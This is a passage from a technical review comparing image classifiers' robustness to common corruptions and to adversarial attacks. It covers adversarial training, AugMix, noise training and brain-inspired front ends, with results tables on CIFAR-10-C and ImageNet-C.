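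Most tests of adversarially trained networks on corrupted images used networks trained to withstand large perturbations. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, varied the limit on perturbation size. A limit of 1/255 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from about 74.5% with ordinary training to 82.7%, but the usual limit of 8/255 lowered it slightly, to 73.8%. They attribute the drop to larger limits reducing accuracy on clean images, which eventually cancels the benefit.

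Beyond a small limit, then, training against larger attacks made the network worse at handling corruptions. (The adversarially trained network of Yin and colleagues did better than this on CIFAR-10-C, but it was a much larger network.)

Photographs benefited far less. The table compares the best version of each method. The last column is for 100 of the ImageNet categories:

| Training | Clean CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
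|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 93.3 | 82.7 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 48.4 |
| Gaussian noise on half of the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 55.2 |
| AugMix with a consistency penalty | 95.0 | 88.6 | 59.3 |

AugMix blends several altered copies of each training image and penalizes the network for answering differently on different copies. It beat adversarial training on both sets without using any attacks during training. The noise-trained network had an unfair advantage because Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions in the test. Adversarial training and noise training each made fog and contrast loss harder for CIFAR-10 networks, even though the researchers had tuned both methods for corruptions.

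The best L2 limit for training perturbations on CIFAR-10 was only 0.1, while the corruptions are about ten times larger or more. Training on the worst perturbations within this small limit therefore improved average accuracy on much larger corruptions. Kireev and colleagues contrast this with accuracy under attack, where the improvement doesn't extend much beyond the limit used in training.

Training on noisy images can fail to protect a network against perturbations smaller than the training noise. When Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every training image, the network's loss was lowest near that noise level and higher for images with less noise. The network had learned to handle images about as far from the originals as the noisy copies typically were, but not images closer to the originals. Leaving half of the training images clean fixed the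 problem.

Gains on synthetic corruptions like those in ImageNet-C do not necessarily transfer to natural changes in how people take photographs, according to a 2020 study by Taori and colleagues that Kireev and colleagues cite. But another group found that training against synthetic blur also helped with naturally blurred photographs.

### Brain-inspired networks without recurrence

Several networks copy features of the visual system other than recurrence. VOneNet, which Dapello and colleagues built in 2020, has a fixed first stage modelled on V1, followed by an ordinary convolutional network. The filters in the first stage respond to edges of particular widths and orientations, and random noise imitates the variable firing of neurons. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) reports that VOneNets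 did better than ordinary networks both on common corruptions and under white-box attack.

The noise makes it hard to tell how much the V1 filters contribute. During training, it exposes the later layers to noisy input, much as Rusak and colleagues did on purpose. During an attack, it can mask the gradient unless the attacker averages over many runs. A gain in robust accuracy could therefore come from the filters, from training with noise, or from an attack that averaged over too few runs.

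Piper and colleagues went one stage further back and modelled the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and V1. Their block adjusts each point to the local brightness, subtracts the surround from the centre and, in one of its two pathways, divides by the local contrast. It has no steps in time, and none of its operations is random. They put it in front of two convolutional networks, alone and followed by the V1 stage, and tested them on Tiny ImageNet-C. The figures are gains in accuracy relative to the same network without a front end, so 10% would raise an accuracy of 30% to 33%:

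| Front end | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 stage | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retinal block | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 18.1% | 20.7% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures, 12.3% for the retinal block and 18.5% for both. Clean accuracy fell by 4% or less in relative terms. Accuracy improved in all four groups of corruptions, including weather and digital damage, where adversarial training often lowers accuracy. Adjusting for local brightness and contrast is a plausible reason, because it partly undoes fog and low contrast. The study did not test attacks, so it shows only that a fixed feedforward stage can improve average robustness to corruptions.

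*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) tested two other features of primate vision under attack. One network samples the image most densely at a fixation point and more sparsely around it, like the cones in the retina. The other has separate branches that process the area around the fixation point at four scales. At test time, both networks average their outputs over the same five fixation points for every image, so the results don't depend on chance.

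Averaging over several views can help by itself, so the researchers included an ordinary network that averaged its answers over five crops. Under PGD at L-infinity limits of 0.02 or less, the new networks were up to about 30 points more accurate than the better of the two baselines. The attacks passed the gradient through the whole mechanism, and the gain was about the same with 20 steps as with five. But on CIFAR-10, every network without adversarial training had close to zero accuracy at a limit of 0.05, and the adversarially trained network was more robust throughout.

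Reddy and colleagues obtained the gain at small limits with feedforward ResNets, and it is about as well supported as any gain reported for a recurrent network without adversarial training. Another approach, training networks to predict recordings from the visual cortex while they learn to classify, doesn't need recurrence either. If a recurrent network modelled on the brain is more robust than an ordinary one, we should therefore check whether its filters, normalization, sampling, noise or training are responsible before crediting its recurrent connections.

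### How well one score predicts the other

Laugros and colleagues conclude that robustness to attacks and robustness to natural degradation are independent. In their measurements, however, training on PGD perturbations seems to have helped with some kinds of damage and hurt with others. The score for noise rose from 0.81 to 0.95 and the score for blur from 0.78 to 0.94, while contrast fell from 0.87 to 0.75 and translation from 0.89 to 0.81. The average over the ten kinds of damage stayed at 0.85 because the gains and losses cancelled out. A different choice of ten could have produced a positive or a negative relation.

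The relation also depends on which networks are compared. In the comparison by Rusak and colleagues, the three networks without adversarial training ranked in the same order on ImageNet-C and under attack. The adversarially trained network broke this pattern, because it was the worst on ImageNet-C and the best under attack. High accuracy on corruptions is therefore a weak sign of slightly greater robustness to attack among similarly trained networks, and no sign of it when the kind of training differs. Accuracy on noise seems to be the most informative part of the score, at least for small images, while higher accuracy on fog and low contrast may even go with lower robustness.

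None of these comparisons included recurrent networks, and nearly all the networks were convolutional ones from 2021 or earlier. Few recurrent networks have been tested on both natural degradation and attacks, and the results are inconclusive. The feedback connections that Choksi and colleagues added to VGG16 helped it slightly on both, while FlyNet did well only under random noise.

The samples also provide little evidence about occlusion, the kind of damage for which the case for recurrence is strongest. ImageNet-C doesn't include it. Laugros and colleagues tested it with squares covering 5 to 15% of the image size, and adversarial training left the score almost unchanged, at 0.93 to 0.95 compared with 0.95 for the ordinary network. Squares that small barely affected the ordinary network either, so this result doesn't show whether robustness to attacks is related to recognizing objects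 that are mostly hidden.
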